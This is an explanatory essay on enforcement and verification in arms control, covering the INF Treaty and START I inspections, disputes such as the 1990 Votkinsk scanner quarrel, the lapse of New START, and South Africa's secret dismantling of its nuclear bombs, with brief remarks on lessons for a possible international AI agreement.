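# Enforcement successes in arms control, what set them apart from failures, and what an AI agreement could repeat

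## What enforcement means and how to judge a success

Arms control means that states limit or give up weapons under agreements with one another. Enforcement is anything outsiders do to make a state keep such an agreement or obey a binding decision of the United Nations Security Council, including inspections, threats, sanctions, rewards and sometimes bombing. Compliance means that the state does what the agreement or decision requires, whatever its motive.

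A few states have given up weapons or accepted strict limits under outside monitoring or pressure. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles under two treaties signed in 1987 and 1991. South Africa dismantled a small nuclear arsenal, Libya abandoned its weapons programmes in 2003, Syria surrendered chemical weapons from 2013, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Iraq in the 1990s and North Korea are the standard examples of failure.

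The American strategist Fred Iklé identified the central difficulty before any of these agreements existed. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh what it gains by cheating. He took up the problem again a year later in an article titled "After Detection—What?" Four decades later, governments had far more tools for dealing with violators, but the defence analyst Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, found few examples of a state returning to compliance without a change of regime. Roberts was writing before the bargains with Libya, Syria and Iran, so those cases are a fair test of his pessimism.

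Some researchers, company leaders and officials now want states to agree on limits for the most capable AI systems, and any such limit would immediately run into Iklé's problem. A government that held its own developers back would want to know whether its rivals had done the same, and what it could do if they had not. Much of the evidence on how states behave in that position comes from nuclear and chemical disarmament, where governments have let foreign inspectors into programmes they would rather have kept secret. That evidence may not fully apply to AI, because inspecting an AI system is very different from inspecting a missile.

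### Who can enforce an agreement

The first enforcers of a treaty are the other parties to it. In a treaty between two states, each watches the other and can answer a violation by rebuilding the weapons it gave up, or by building more. Iklé, as Roberts recounts, doubted that restoring the old balance would deter anyone. If the worst that can happen to a cheat is a return to where it stood before the treaty, it risks nothing by cheating ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). In his view, punishment had to leave the violator worse off, so the injured state had to accept a bigger defence budget and a more dangerous military competition.

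Treaties with many members weaken the motive to punish cheating, because most governments will not make sacrifices over violations that do not endanger them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all members except the five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. Roberts observes that its Middle Eastern members took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

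Multilateral treaties therefore rely on permanent inspection agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that the NPT's members without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors measure material, visit sites and report what they find, but they cannot punish violations.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons outright since it took effect in 1997. Its inspectors check what members declare, watch the destruction of stockpiles and investigate alleged violations. The OPCW too leaves sanctions and the use of force to states and the Security Council.

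On paper, the route from an IAEA inspector to the Security Council is automatic. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, Article XII.C of the agency's statute requires inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General, who must report it to the 35-state Board of Governors. If the Board agrees that a violation has occurred, it must inform all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance, but this is a mild penalty for a state that wants nuclear weapons.

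Iran's case shows the limits of this route. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained uranium traces at sites it had never declared. In September 2026 the Board voted to send that finding, along with later resolutions, to the Security Council. The Express Tribune (2026) reported 23 votes in favor, 3 against and 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can each veto any action the Council might take. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, including its three plants for enriching uranium (concentrating the isotope that reactors and bombs use). The IAEA can record the refusal but cannot force Iran to admit inspectors.

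The Security Council can do more. It can order sanctions that bind every UN member and can authorise war, provided that none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) among its fifteen casts a veto. The IAEA's statute describes it as the organ with the main responsibility for international peace and security, and Roberts calls it the final arbiter for the major multilateral arms treaties. In 1992 the five declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace, which is the UN Charter's wording for situations that may justify force. By the end of the decade they had fallen out over Iraq and could agree on little about North Korea. According to Roberts, the Council's founders assumed only that the five members' interests would converge when a threat was bad enough, not that they would agree about everything.

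When they do not converge, a powerful state, usually the United States, can act alone or with a few allies. Roberts thought this might remove a particular arsenal but would also cause resentment that would make the next coalition harder to assemble.

### The means of enforcement

Inspection is the mildest tool, and most of the others depend on it, because governments struggle to build support for punishing a violation they cannot document. Inspection also deters violations to some degree by itself. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (safeguards are the agency's verification measures) attributes this effect to the risk of early detection. It also states that nobody can really quantify the effect and that absolute assurance is impossible.

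Sanctions cut a state off from trade, finance or technology. Iklé expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and expected the states imposing them to lose patience. Sanctions remain the usual step after a finding of non-compliance. In 2025, for example, the Security Council's six earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force, as the British ambassador Kitsell (2025) told the IAEA's Board that November.

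A positive inducement is a benefit given in return for compliance, such as trade or diplomatic recognition. Sanctions relief also counts, although it can equally be described as ending a punishment, and the difference affects what the target has to believe.

A state can enforce arms control by threatening force or by using it to destroy the weapons or the factories. Destruction needs no cooperation from the target, but it does not produce an inventory of what remains. After the strikes on Iran's enrichment plants, inspectors could not get in to account for the remaining enriched uranium.

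### Threats and the promises that go with them

Compellence means using threats or punishment to make a state do something, or undo something it has done. For example, a government might be told to dismantle an enrichment plant or lose its oil exports. Deterrence means using threats only to keep a state from acting. This is generally easier, because the state can comply by doing nothing and doesn't have to be seen backing down.

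US compellent threats succeed less than a third of the time on the usual counts. The common explanation is that the threats were too weak or looked like bluffs. The political scientist Reid Pauly offers another in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on coercion and nuclear weapons, which is that a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the punishment by giving in. A target that expects to be punished either way has little reason to give up its weapons.

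A state threatened with punishment needs a coercive assurance, which is a believable promise that the punishment will not come if it complies. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this from ordinary reassurance because the promise carries no goodwill, and the state making it does intend harm if the other refuses.

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States combined a threat, an inducement and a coercive assurance. The threat was to invade Cuba unless the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The inducement was a secret offer to take American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey, and the assurance was a pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. Pauly argues in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, his book's conclusion, that the pledge mattered more than the Jupiters. He relies on the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali,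 who found in Russian archives that Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept the American terms without the missile trade. Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority reading, but the distinction between inducement and assurance holds whichever one persuaded Khrushchev.

His clearest example is a ransomware attack. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used a program called WannaCry to lock the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Victims could not doubt the threat because their files were already locked. But the hackers gave no sign that payment would bring the files back, and after a week only about 300 victims had paid. Some of the others presumably had backups, so the figure overstates the effect of this missing assurance, but it is still very low for such a credible threat.

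Steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder for the target to believe that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly (2024) named this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. For instance, a government that moves bombers within range of its target shows that it is ready to attack, but also gives the target reason to think that the attack will come even if it complies. Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro similarly conclude in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less credible, though a reputation for restraint can repair the assurances.

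*When Do Threats Work?* lists several reasons for targets to be suspicious that recur in the nuclear cases. The same sanctions may punish several things at once, so giving up a weapons programme brings no relief while a dispute over human rights or missiles continues. A spoiler at home or abroad may be able to punish the target even after it has complied, such as a legislature that refuses to lift sanctions or a hostile neighbour with its own air force. A state that admits to a secret laboratory may also provide grounds for the next demand.

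Pauly's remedies follow from this list. The coercing state can tie each demand to its own punishment, control the spoilers, and tell the target how much it already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new. He also expects a promise to lift sanctions to be harder to make credible than a promise not to use force. Bombers are usually on the ground during negotiations and only have to stay there, whereas sanctions are already hurting the target and someone has to act to lift them. According to figures in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the US Treasury added twice as many people, companies and vessels to its sanctions lists between 2009 and 2019 as it removed.

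### What inspectors can confirm

Disarmament normally starts with a declaration, in which a state lists the weapons, materials and sites that the agreement covers. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are as the state described them, and whether it is complete, meaning that the state declared everything it should have. If a government reports 50 kilograms of plutonium in one store and inspectors find 50 kilograms there, the declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the government has a second store that it didn't report.

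Inspectors can check correctness largely by counting and measuring, but to check completeness they have to look for things that may not exist, in places nobody has told them about. When diplomats negotiated the model for NPT inspection agreements, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1971, they rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to the material that a state reported. For the next twenty years the agency still looked mostly at declared facilities. It now also searches for undeclared material and activities across the whole country. Its most favourable verdict, which it calls the broader conclusion and first reached for a state in 1999, rests on finding no indications of anything hidden. Inspectors cannot fully prove that nothing is hidden, and the strength of the verdict depends heavily on how thoroughly they were able to search.

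Some agreements have a verifiable endpoint, a final state that inspectors can confirm has been reached. If a treaty requires the destruction of 100 listed missiles, the job ends when inspectors have watched the last one being burned or cut up. A promise never to work on biological weapons has no such endpoint. Defensive research stays legal, much of the relevant equipment sits in private firms, and Roberts describes the line between permitted and prohibited work as murky. Reaching an endpoint does not show that the original list was complete, but it gives both sides a date on which they can agree that the required work is done.

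### Four tests for a success

Governments like to announce successes, and the word "success" can describe very different results. Four questions help in judging each case: were the declared weapons eliminated, was the declaration complete, did the result last, and did enforcement cause it?

Removal is the easiest to judge, because it leaves physical evidence and often an inspector's signature. It is also the result that makes everyone involved look best. Syria met the test of removal when OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the chemical weapons it had declared, but it failed on completeness because it kept others hidden. Completeness can take decades to judge, sometimes until a government falls and its archives open, so an early verdict on it deserves less trust than one on removal.

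A result may not last, either because the disarmed state starts again or because the states that pressed it to disarm go back on their word. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions that it had waived under the Iran deal, and in 2011 American and British aircraft helped topple the Libyan leader who had given up his weapons programmes eight years earlier. These failures differ from a state secretly rebuilding its arsenal, and the next government offered such a deal will draw a different lesson from them. A fixed-term agreement should be judged by whether its limits held for the agreed number of years, even if they then expired.

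Cause is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the state would have done without pressure. Timing alone proves little, since a government may disarm just after a threat for reasons of its own, and it has an interest in hiding those reasons if they are embarrassing. The best evidence comes from internal papers, recordings and the later testimony of the people who made the decision, and it can overturn the familiar account. Pauly concludes in *When Do Threats Work?* that South Africa's white leaders scrapped their bombs to keep them from a Black-majority government, after years of foreign pressure had failed. Such a case is weak evidence about whether threats work, but it can still teach us a good deal about inspection, because a state that disarms for its own reasons has to convince everyone else that it has done so.

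## 1987 to 2001: inspection and destruction under the INF Treaty and START I

No outside power could have made the United States and the Soviet Union destroy their missiles, because both had vetoes in the Security Council and no other country was strong enough to threaten them. The INF Treaty and START I gave no role to an international agency, so each side had to inspect the other and decide for itself how to respond to cheating.

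Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and gave them three years from 1 June 1988 to destroy the ones they had. The ban included the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and could reach targets throughout Europe, and the American cruise missiles and Pershing II ballistic missiles that NATO had stationed in Western Europe in response. The Pershings could hit important Soviet targets within minutes. The treaty did not limit nuclear warheads. The German arms control specialist Wolfgang Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that each side removed the warheads before destroying a missile, and that the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling them.

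### From the first lists to the factory gates

Each government first gave the other a list, accurate as of 1 November 1987, of its missiles, launchers, support equipment and sites, and updated it once the treaty was in force. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites after correcting for double counting, and the United States declared 31. From then on, each side had to give 30 days' notice before destroying missiles and report when it moved missiles between sites. The two governments sent these messages through offices in Washington and Moscow connected by a permanent satellite link.

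Baseline inspections from 1 July to 29 August 1988 then checked the lists against what was at the sites. The Pentagon had created the On-Site Inspection Agency for the job that January, and the agency started work in February with 42 people in a vacant office at Coast Guard headquarters, according to Joseph Harahan's 1993 official history of the agency. Its ten-person teams had 24 hours at each site to count everything the treaty covered. They carried out 129 inspections in the 60 days, while Soviet teams carried out 31 at American sites. Inspectors also measured and weighed the missiles, and both sides used these figures as the standard for later inspections. Richter reports that the results generally confirmed the lists.

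Neither side could destroy anything unless the other's inspectors were present. The Soviet Union named eight elimination sites and the United States four. Crews could burn, explode or crush the missile stages, and they had to cut cruise missile airframes in two. The treaty also let each side eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them unarmed during the first six months. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s while Americans watched, and the United States launched none. Each side could also keep up to 15 disabled missiles for display.

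The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in all. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s and 957 shorter-range SS-12s and SS-23s. The American total consisted of 234 Pershing IIs, 443 cruise missiles and 169 older Pershing IAs. Adding up Richter's figures for each type gives the following pace:

| Missiles destroyed | June 1988 to May 1989 | June 1989 to May 1990 | June 1990 to May 1991 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
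| Soviet Union | 1,022 | 624 | 200 | 1,846 |
| United States | 333 | 162 | 351 | 846 |

Because the Soviet Union had started with more than twice as many missiles, the negotiators wanted the two sides to be level near the end rather than at each step. By the 29th month, each side's deployed launchers could hold missiles carrying no more than 171 warheads in total, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s with three warheads each.

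After the missiles were removed from a base, inspectors made a close-out visit to confirm that all treaty-related activity there had stopped. Demolished structures had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had seen them. Many sites were later reused, and some SS-20 bases became home to the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

To stop banned missiles from returning, each side could make short-notice inspections for 13 years, with 20 a year allowed for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspecting country gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was flying in, but did not name the site until the team had landed. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container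 large enough to hold a banned item. If they wanted a photograph, their hosts took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. The team's report could contain only facts, because the governments judged compliance themselves.

These visits covered only sites on the declared lists, though they are sometimes described as "anytime, anywhere" inspections. Each side relied on satellites and spies to monitor the rest of the other's country. The treaty made satellite monitoring a little easier by forbidding either side to hide its missiles from satellites. Up to six times a year, either government could also choose one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles and ask it to open the roofs of the missile shelters there and show what was inside.

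The last kind of inspection was continuous. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made Pershing II motors. Votkinsk had stopped assembling the banned SS-20 but was still assembling the permitted SS-25. Stages of the two missiles looked alike and, according to Richter, differed in length by only a few centimetres, so the United States feared that SS-20s might leave the plant passed off as SS-25s.

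The inspectors watched the exits and patrolled the perimeter of each factory but never went inside. Every vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through a single gate, where the inspectors could measure its load, and eight times a year they could have a missile canister opened. Some researchers now want to adapt this arrangement for data centres. The inspectors' work was tedious, with 12-hour shifts in a small metal building. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse at Votkinsk, said 30 people were confined to about two and a half acres and had to ask a day in advance to go out.

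The United States had carried out 540 INF Treaty inspections and the other side 311 by the time inspections ended on 31 May 2001, according to the State Department release *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (International Information Programs, 2001).

### START I and the problem of counting warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) applied similar methods to the long-range weapons that the two countries aimed at each other's territory. Under the INF Treaty, any SS-20 found after 1991 was a violation. Inspection under START I was harder in one respect, because both sides kept thousands of weapons and inspectors had to confirm that neither had more than the treaty allowed.

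Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed START I on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 delivery vehicles (intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 2,500 delivery vehicles and 10,271 accountable warheads, and the United States had 2,246 and 10,563.

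START I calculated each side's accountable warheads by rule, so the total could differ from the number it really had. The negotiators assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed, so every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads. The rules undercounted the weapons on bombers. A bomber that was not equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. Each of the first 150 American cruise missile bombers counted as ten, although some could carry twenty. Both sides could therefore have well over 6,000 real warheads and still comply with the limit of 6,000, but each could calculate the other's accountable total from things it could observe.

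Inspectors then had to check that a missile carried no more warheads than its assigned number. Up to ten times a year, each side could pick a deployed missile and have the host expose the front end, with sensitive parts covered, so that inspectors could count the warheads. This was one of twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition in the treaty. Others repeated the INF pattern of baseline, elimination and close-out visits, or were meant to detect the secret assembly of mobile missiles. American monitors stayed at the Votkinsk gate. Each side relied heavily on satellites to check bombers. The United States chopped up B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for the other side to photograph.

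START I also covered telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, which help outsiders work out how much the missile can lift and how many warheads it can release. The treaty banned encryption of these signals, with a few exceptions, and required each side to give the other recordings of its tests and the information needed to interpret them.

The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four joined the treaty, and the last three agreed to give up their nuclear weapons, which delayed the treaty's start until December 1994. The ceiling on warheads then fell in three stages, to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven. The United States and Russia met the final deadline on 5 December 2001, with roughly 5,900 and 5,500 accountable warheads.

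### The quarrels of March 1990

Under the INF Treaty, the officers at a site first tried to settle disagreements themselves and passed any they could not settle to their governments. The governments could then take them to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that began meeting in Geneva in June 1988. The commission spent much of its first 18 months on the inspections at the two factory gates, and in December 1989 the two sides signed an agreement on which equipment the inspectors could use and how.

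Within three months the two sides were arguing about what that agreement allowed. The Americans had installed CargoScan, an X-ray system for looking inside missile canisters, at the Votkinsk gate. Harahan's history describes the dispute almost day by day in a chapter that the Federation of American Scientists has put online. In late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to storing the images on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. On 1 March a railcar came out carrying a missile, and the Soviet side refused to move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors kept it in sight for more than a week.

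On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He then used a separate treaty right to ask them to open the canister, and they did. Two more railcars left after a manual inspection but no scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they changed some procedures without reducing what the scanner could do, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

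The second dispute concerned missiles that had never appeared on any list. On 7 March, East Germany admitted that it had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s and promised to destroy them (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The Soviet Union soon confirmed that it had also sent some to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, with 24 for each country, and dates the transfers to two years before the treaty.

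Moscow argued that it had no duty to destroy or report weapons it no longer owned. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported on 23 March that American officials thought this explanation was probably accurate but still accused the Soviet Union of bad faith. In 1987 Soviet negotiators had objected strongly to West Germany's Pershing IAs, which were also held by an ally, and West Germany had promised to scrap them. In April 1990 Soviet officials said instead that the people who transferred the SS-23s had not told the leadership.

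The missiles were few and apparently had no nuclear warheads, but they exposed a serious weakness. The Republican congressman Henry Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, pointed out that the Pentagon had estimated in 1988 that the Soviet Union had "over 75" SS-23s. The Soviet declaration listed 200 at the signing and another 39 when the treaty took effect. American intelligence could not tell whether that list was complete. Inspectors could not have found the missing missiles either, because they had no right to visit Eastern European army bases that were not on the list.

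The affair ended slowly, outside the treaty's inspection system. Germany destroyed the East German missiles in 1991, and the Czechs destroyed theirs in 1996. Slovakia and Bulgaria rejected an American request in 1997 to destroy theirs, but Slovakia agreed in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002.

### Reciprocity as enforcement

Neither superpower suspended its reductions over these disputes. At the end of May 1990 the United States still had 351 INF missiles to destroy, including 128 Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union had 200 SS-20s. Either could have stopped and kept its remaining missiles if it had decided that the other was cheating. The Pershings mattered especially to Moscow, which had opposed their deployment in Europe before it began. The United States could therefore have punished Soviet cheating by keeping them, without needing a vote, a coalition or new weapons.

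Soviet leaders used the same leverage before the treaty took effect. In February 1988 the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, announced that SS-12s would leave East Germany and Czechoslovakia ahead of schedule. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to Dismantle SS-12 Missiles Before Treaty Vote* reported that the Soviet Union would not fully destroy the missiles until the US Senate ratified the treaty.

Inspection rights were also reciprocal. In the Americans' first weeks at Votkinsk, equal treatment for them and for the Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, was already a significant issue between the American team and plant officials. Officials who made life difficult for the Americans had to expect the same for the Soviet inspectors.

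The INF Treaty is a partial answer to Iklé's doubt that a return to the old balance would deter a cheat. If the Soviet Union had violated the treaty in 1990, it could have lost the removal of the Pershings and probably the START negotiations, both of which it wanted. But reciprocity deters only a violator that values what it would lose, and this is the main difficulty with the case for it.

Both governments plainly wanted the cuts. Gorbachev accepted a treaty under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the Soviet Union finished several categories early. The strongest evidence is that in 1991 and 1992 the two countries announced large reductions in their short-range nuclear weapons with no binding agreement and no inspectors. Richter puts the American stock in Europe at 400 to 600 bombs by October 1991, down from a Cold War peak of 7,400 weapons.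 Russia also brought Soviet short-range weapons home from the other republics. Since the two rivals made these reductions without a treaty, it is hard to credit the threat of a halt for the ones they made under the INF Treaty.

START I is similar. Russia could not afford to maintain the arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and the United States paid for part of the dismantling in the former Soviet republics. Many of those missiles would have been scrapped even without the treaty.

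Still, the Soviet government was eager for the treaty but unwilling to disarm first. Yazov's half-measure with the SS-12s shows that it held on to its missiles until the other side was bound. The stages and inspections made the exchange safe enough for leaders who wanted it, and gave them something to show the sceptics at home. They also survived two bitter disputes in a single month. But both governments were willing to disarm, so these years offer no example of reciprocity forcing an unwilling government to do so, and it failed to do so when it was tested later.

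### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty had no expiry date, but its inspections ended in May 2001, after 13 years. Each side then had to rely on its own intelligence. The United States was raising concerns about Russian violations by 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It first accused Russia publicly in July 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

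The dispute was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials said that Russia had flown it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then a shorter distance from a mobile launcher on land. Together, they said, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed a launch canister. The United States dismissed the display because a canister does not show how far the missile inside can fly. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

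The old inspections would not have settled this, since they covered only listed sites and did not cover new missiles. Telemetry might have helped, but the INF Treaty did not require either side to share it. The United States tried sanctions and started research on its own missile. In December 2018 it gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia continued to deny the violation, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. The threat that had supported the treaty in 1990 was still in place, that the United States would build missiles if the other side kept its own, but by then Russia seems to have wanted the missile more than the treaty.

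START I expired in 2009. New START replaced it in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

Two days later, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal under which both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. If the deal existed, it produced little. After six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no talks were under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry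 Peskov called the absence of any legal framework extremely dangerous and urged a return to negotiations, according to *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty lapsed. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported no concrete agreement. China wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits. It has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each.

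## 1989 to 1994: South Africa dismantles its bombs and proves it afterwards

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It decided to do this alone and in secret, and had no treaty partner from whom it could demand matching cuts. By then, the United States and other countries had spent fourteen years pressing it, without success, to join the NPT and open all its nuclear plants to inspectors.

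A white minority governed South Africa under apartheid, the system of racial separation that the National Party introduced after winning the 1948 election. By the mid-1970s this government felt surrounded. Portugal had left Angola and Mozambique, Cuban troops had arrived in Angola, and the United States had withdrawn its secret support for South Africa's intervention there. South Africa mined a great deal of uranium and had developed its own method of enriching it. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) dates the weapons programme to 1974, when Prime Minister John Vorster redirected a study of nuclear explosives for mining towards weapons. Stumpf (1995), a conference talk by the head of the state Atomic Energy Corporation, dates the official change of purpose to about 1977.

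### The Kalahari crisis of 1977

In 1976 and 1977 South Africa dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert for underground nuclear tests. The cover story was that the crews were drilling for water, but local farmers knew there was none there. Soviet satellites photographed the equipment in July 1977, and on 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Jimmy Carter about it.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reconstructs the crisis from South African and American archives. On 18 August the American ambassador warned the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that a test would have the most serious consequences for relations and that the Security Council might take it up. France threatened to cut off fuel for South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station. Botha denied everything and asked for proof, so the Americans offered him photographs. Carter wrote on a memo that he wanted no test, and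 that the South Africans could lie about their plans if it helped them save face.

Vorster called off the test, which would have used a full-size device containing depleted uranium instead of bomb material. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to develop nuclear explosives. The CIA later judged this a success, but South Africa's leaders did not intend to keep the promise.

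They believed the threats. The South African embassy in Washington reported that UN sanctions were now measurably nearer, and that American policy towards white-ruled southern Africa had a momentum that would be hard to stop. But foreign governments were punishing South Africa for apartheid as well as for its nuclear programme, so signing the NPT would remove only one of their reasons. Andre Buys, who later chaired a working group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company Armscor, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

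Buys said this years later. The crisis also cannot explain why South Africa first wanted a bomb, because P. W. Botha, then the defence minister, had already asked in July 1977, a month before the American warning, for guidelines on producing nuclear weapons. The embassy's reports, written at the time, support the narrower claim that officials expected sanctions to continue even if South Africa gave way on the nuclear issue.

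American policy in the 1980s gave them more reason to expect this. President Ronald Reagan tried to separate the nuclear dispute from the one over apartheid, and told Pik Botha in 1981 that he was not demanding majority rule. Congress disagreed, and in 1986 overrode Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. The act banned nuclear trade until South Africa joined the NPT, but listed the ban among its measures against apartheid. When Pik Botha showed some interest in the treaty that year, an American envoy told him that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. Congress had blocked Reagan's attempt to separate the disputes, and he had nothing to offer its members because most of them objected to apartheid itself.

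Financial sanctions alone cost South Africa $15 billion to $27 billion, according to one estimate that Pauly cites. Even so, a cabinet committee that reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985 confirmed the plan for seven weapons and would not consider signing the NPT. In September 1987, when the IAEA was about to suspend South Africa's membership, P. W. Botha, by then president, announced that he was ready to negotiate over the treaty. The agency put off its decision, and South Africa went on building bombs.

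### Six bombs and part of a seventh

By November 1989 South Africa had six nuclear devices and the uranium core of a seventh. All were of the gun type, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The first was only for demonstration, and the government did not plan to use the others in battle. If the country came under serious threat, the government would first tell Western governments about the bombs privately. If that failed, it would test one openly so that the United States would step in. According to Stumpf, the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

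F. W. de Klerk became president on 20 September 1989. Stumpf remembers him telling a small group of ministers and officials almost at once that he would free the imprisoned African National Congress (ANC) leader Nelson Mandela, move to full democracy, dismantle the bombs and join the NPT. De Klerk approved a dismantling plan in November. The plant that made the uranium for the bombs shut down on 1 February 1990, and the next day he announced Mandela's release and lifted the ban on the ANC. He gave the written order to dismantle the weapons on 26 February.

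Stumpf chaired the committee that ran the dismantlement, and a retired academic audited it. Crews began taking apart the first device in July 1990. They melted down the uranium, cut up or melted the sensitive metal parts and detonated the explosive parts. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed its inspection agreement with the IAEA on 16 September. Stumpf says that the country had fully dismantled its deterrent before it joined. This slightly overstates what had been done, since the last of the weapons uranium returned to his corporation only on the night of 5 September.

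South Africa's declaration to the IAEA that October included a few hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium but did not mention bombs. Officials had planned the omission two years earlier. A Foreign Ministry letter of November 1989 warned that even three years of cleaning would not remove every trace of such uranium from the enrichment plant. It therefore suggested that South Africa admit to enriching the uranium but not to making weapons. By 1991 officials also feared that a confession would invite comparisons with Iraq, where inspectors were then destroying a secret nuclear programme.

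The inspectors did not ask what the uranium had been for. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," Stumpf said later, as quoted by Pauly. The NPT also did not require South Africa to reveal weapons it had destroyed before joining.

De Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993, one day after officials had finished destroying the programme's technical documents. Demetrius Perricos, who led the IAEA team, was relieved. He says in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections by former inspectors, that the agency would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself, because South Africa had too much highly enriched uranium to explain as fuel for a research reactor.

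### Why de Klerk gave up the bombs

Stumpf attributes the decision mainly to the end of the external threat. Cuba had as many as 50,000 soldiers in Angola and agreed in December 1988 to withdraw them. The agreement made the bombs easier to give up, but South Africa still finished another one in 1989 and kept paying for new weapons laboratories. The policy changed only after de Klerk replaced Botha, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

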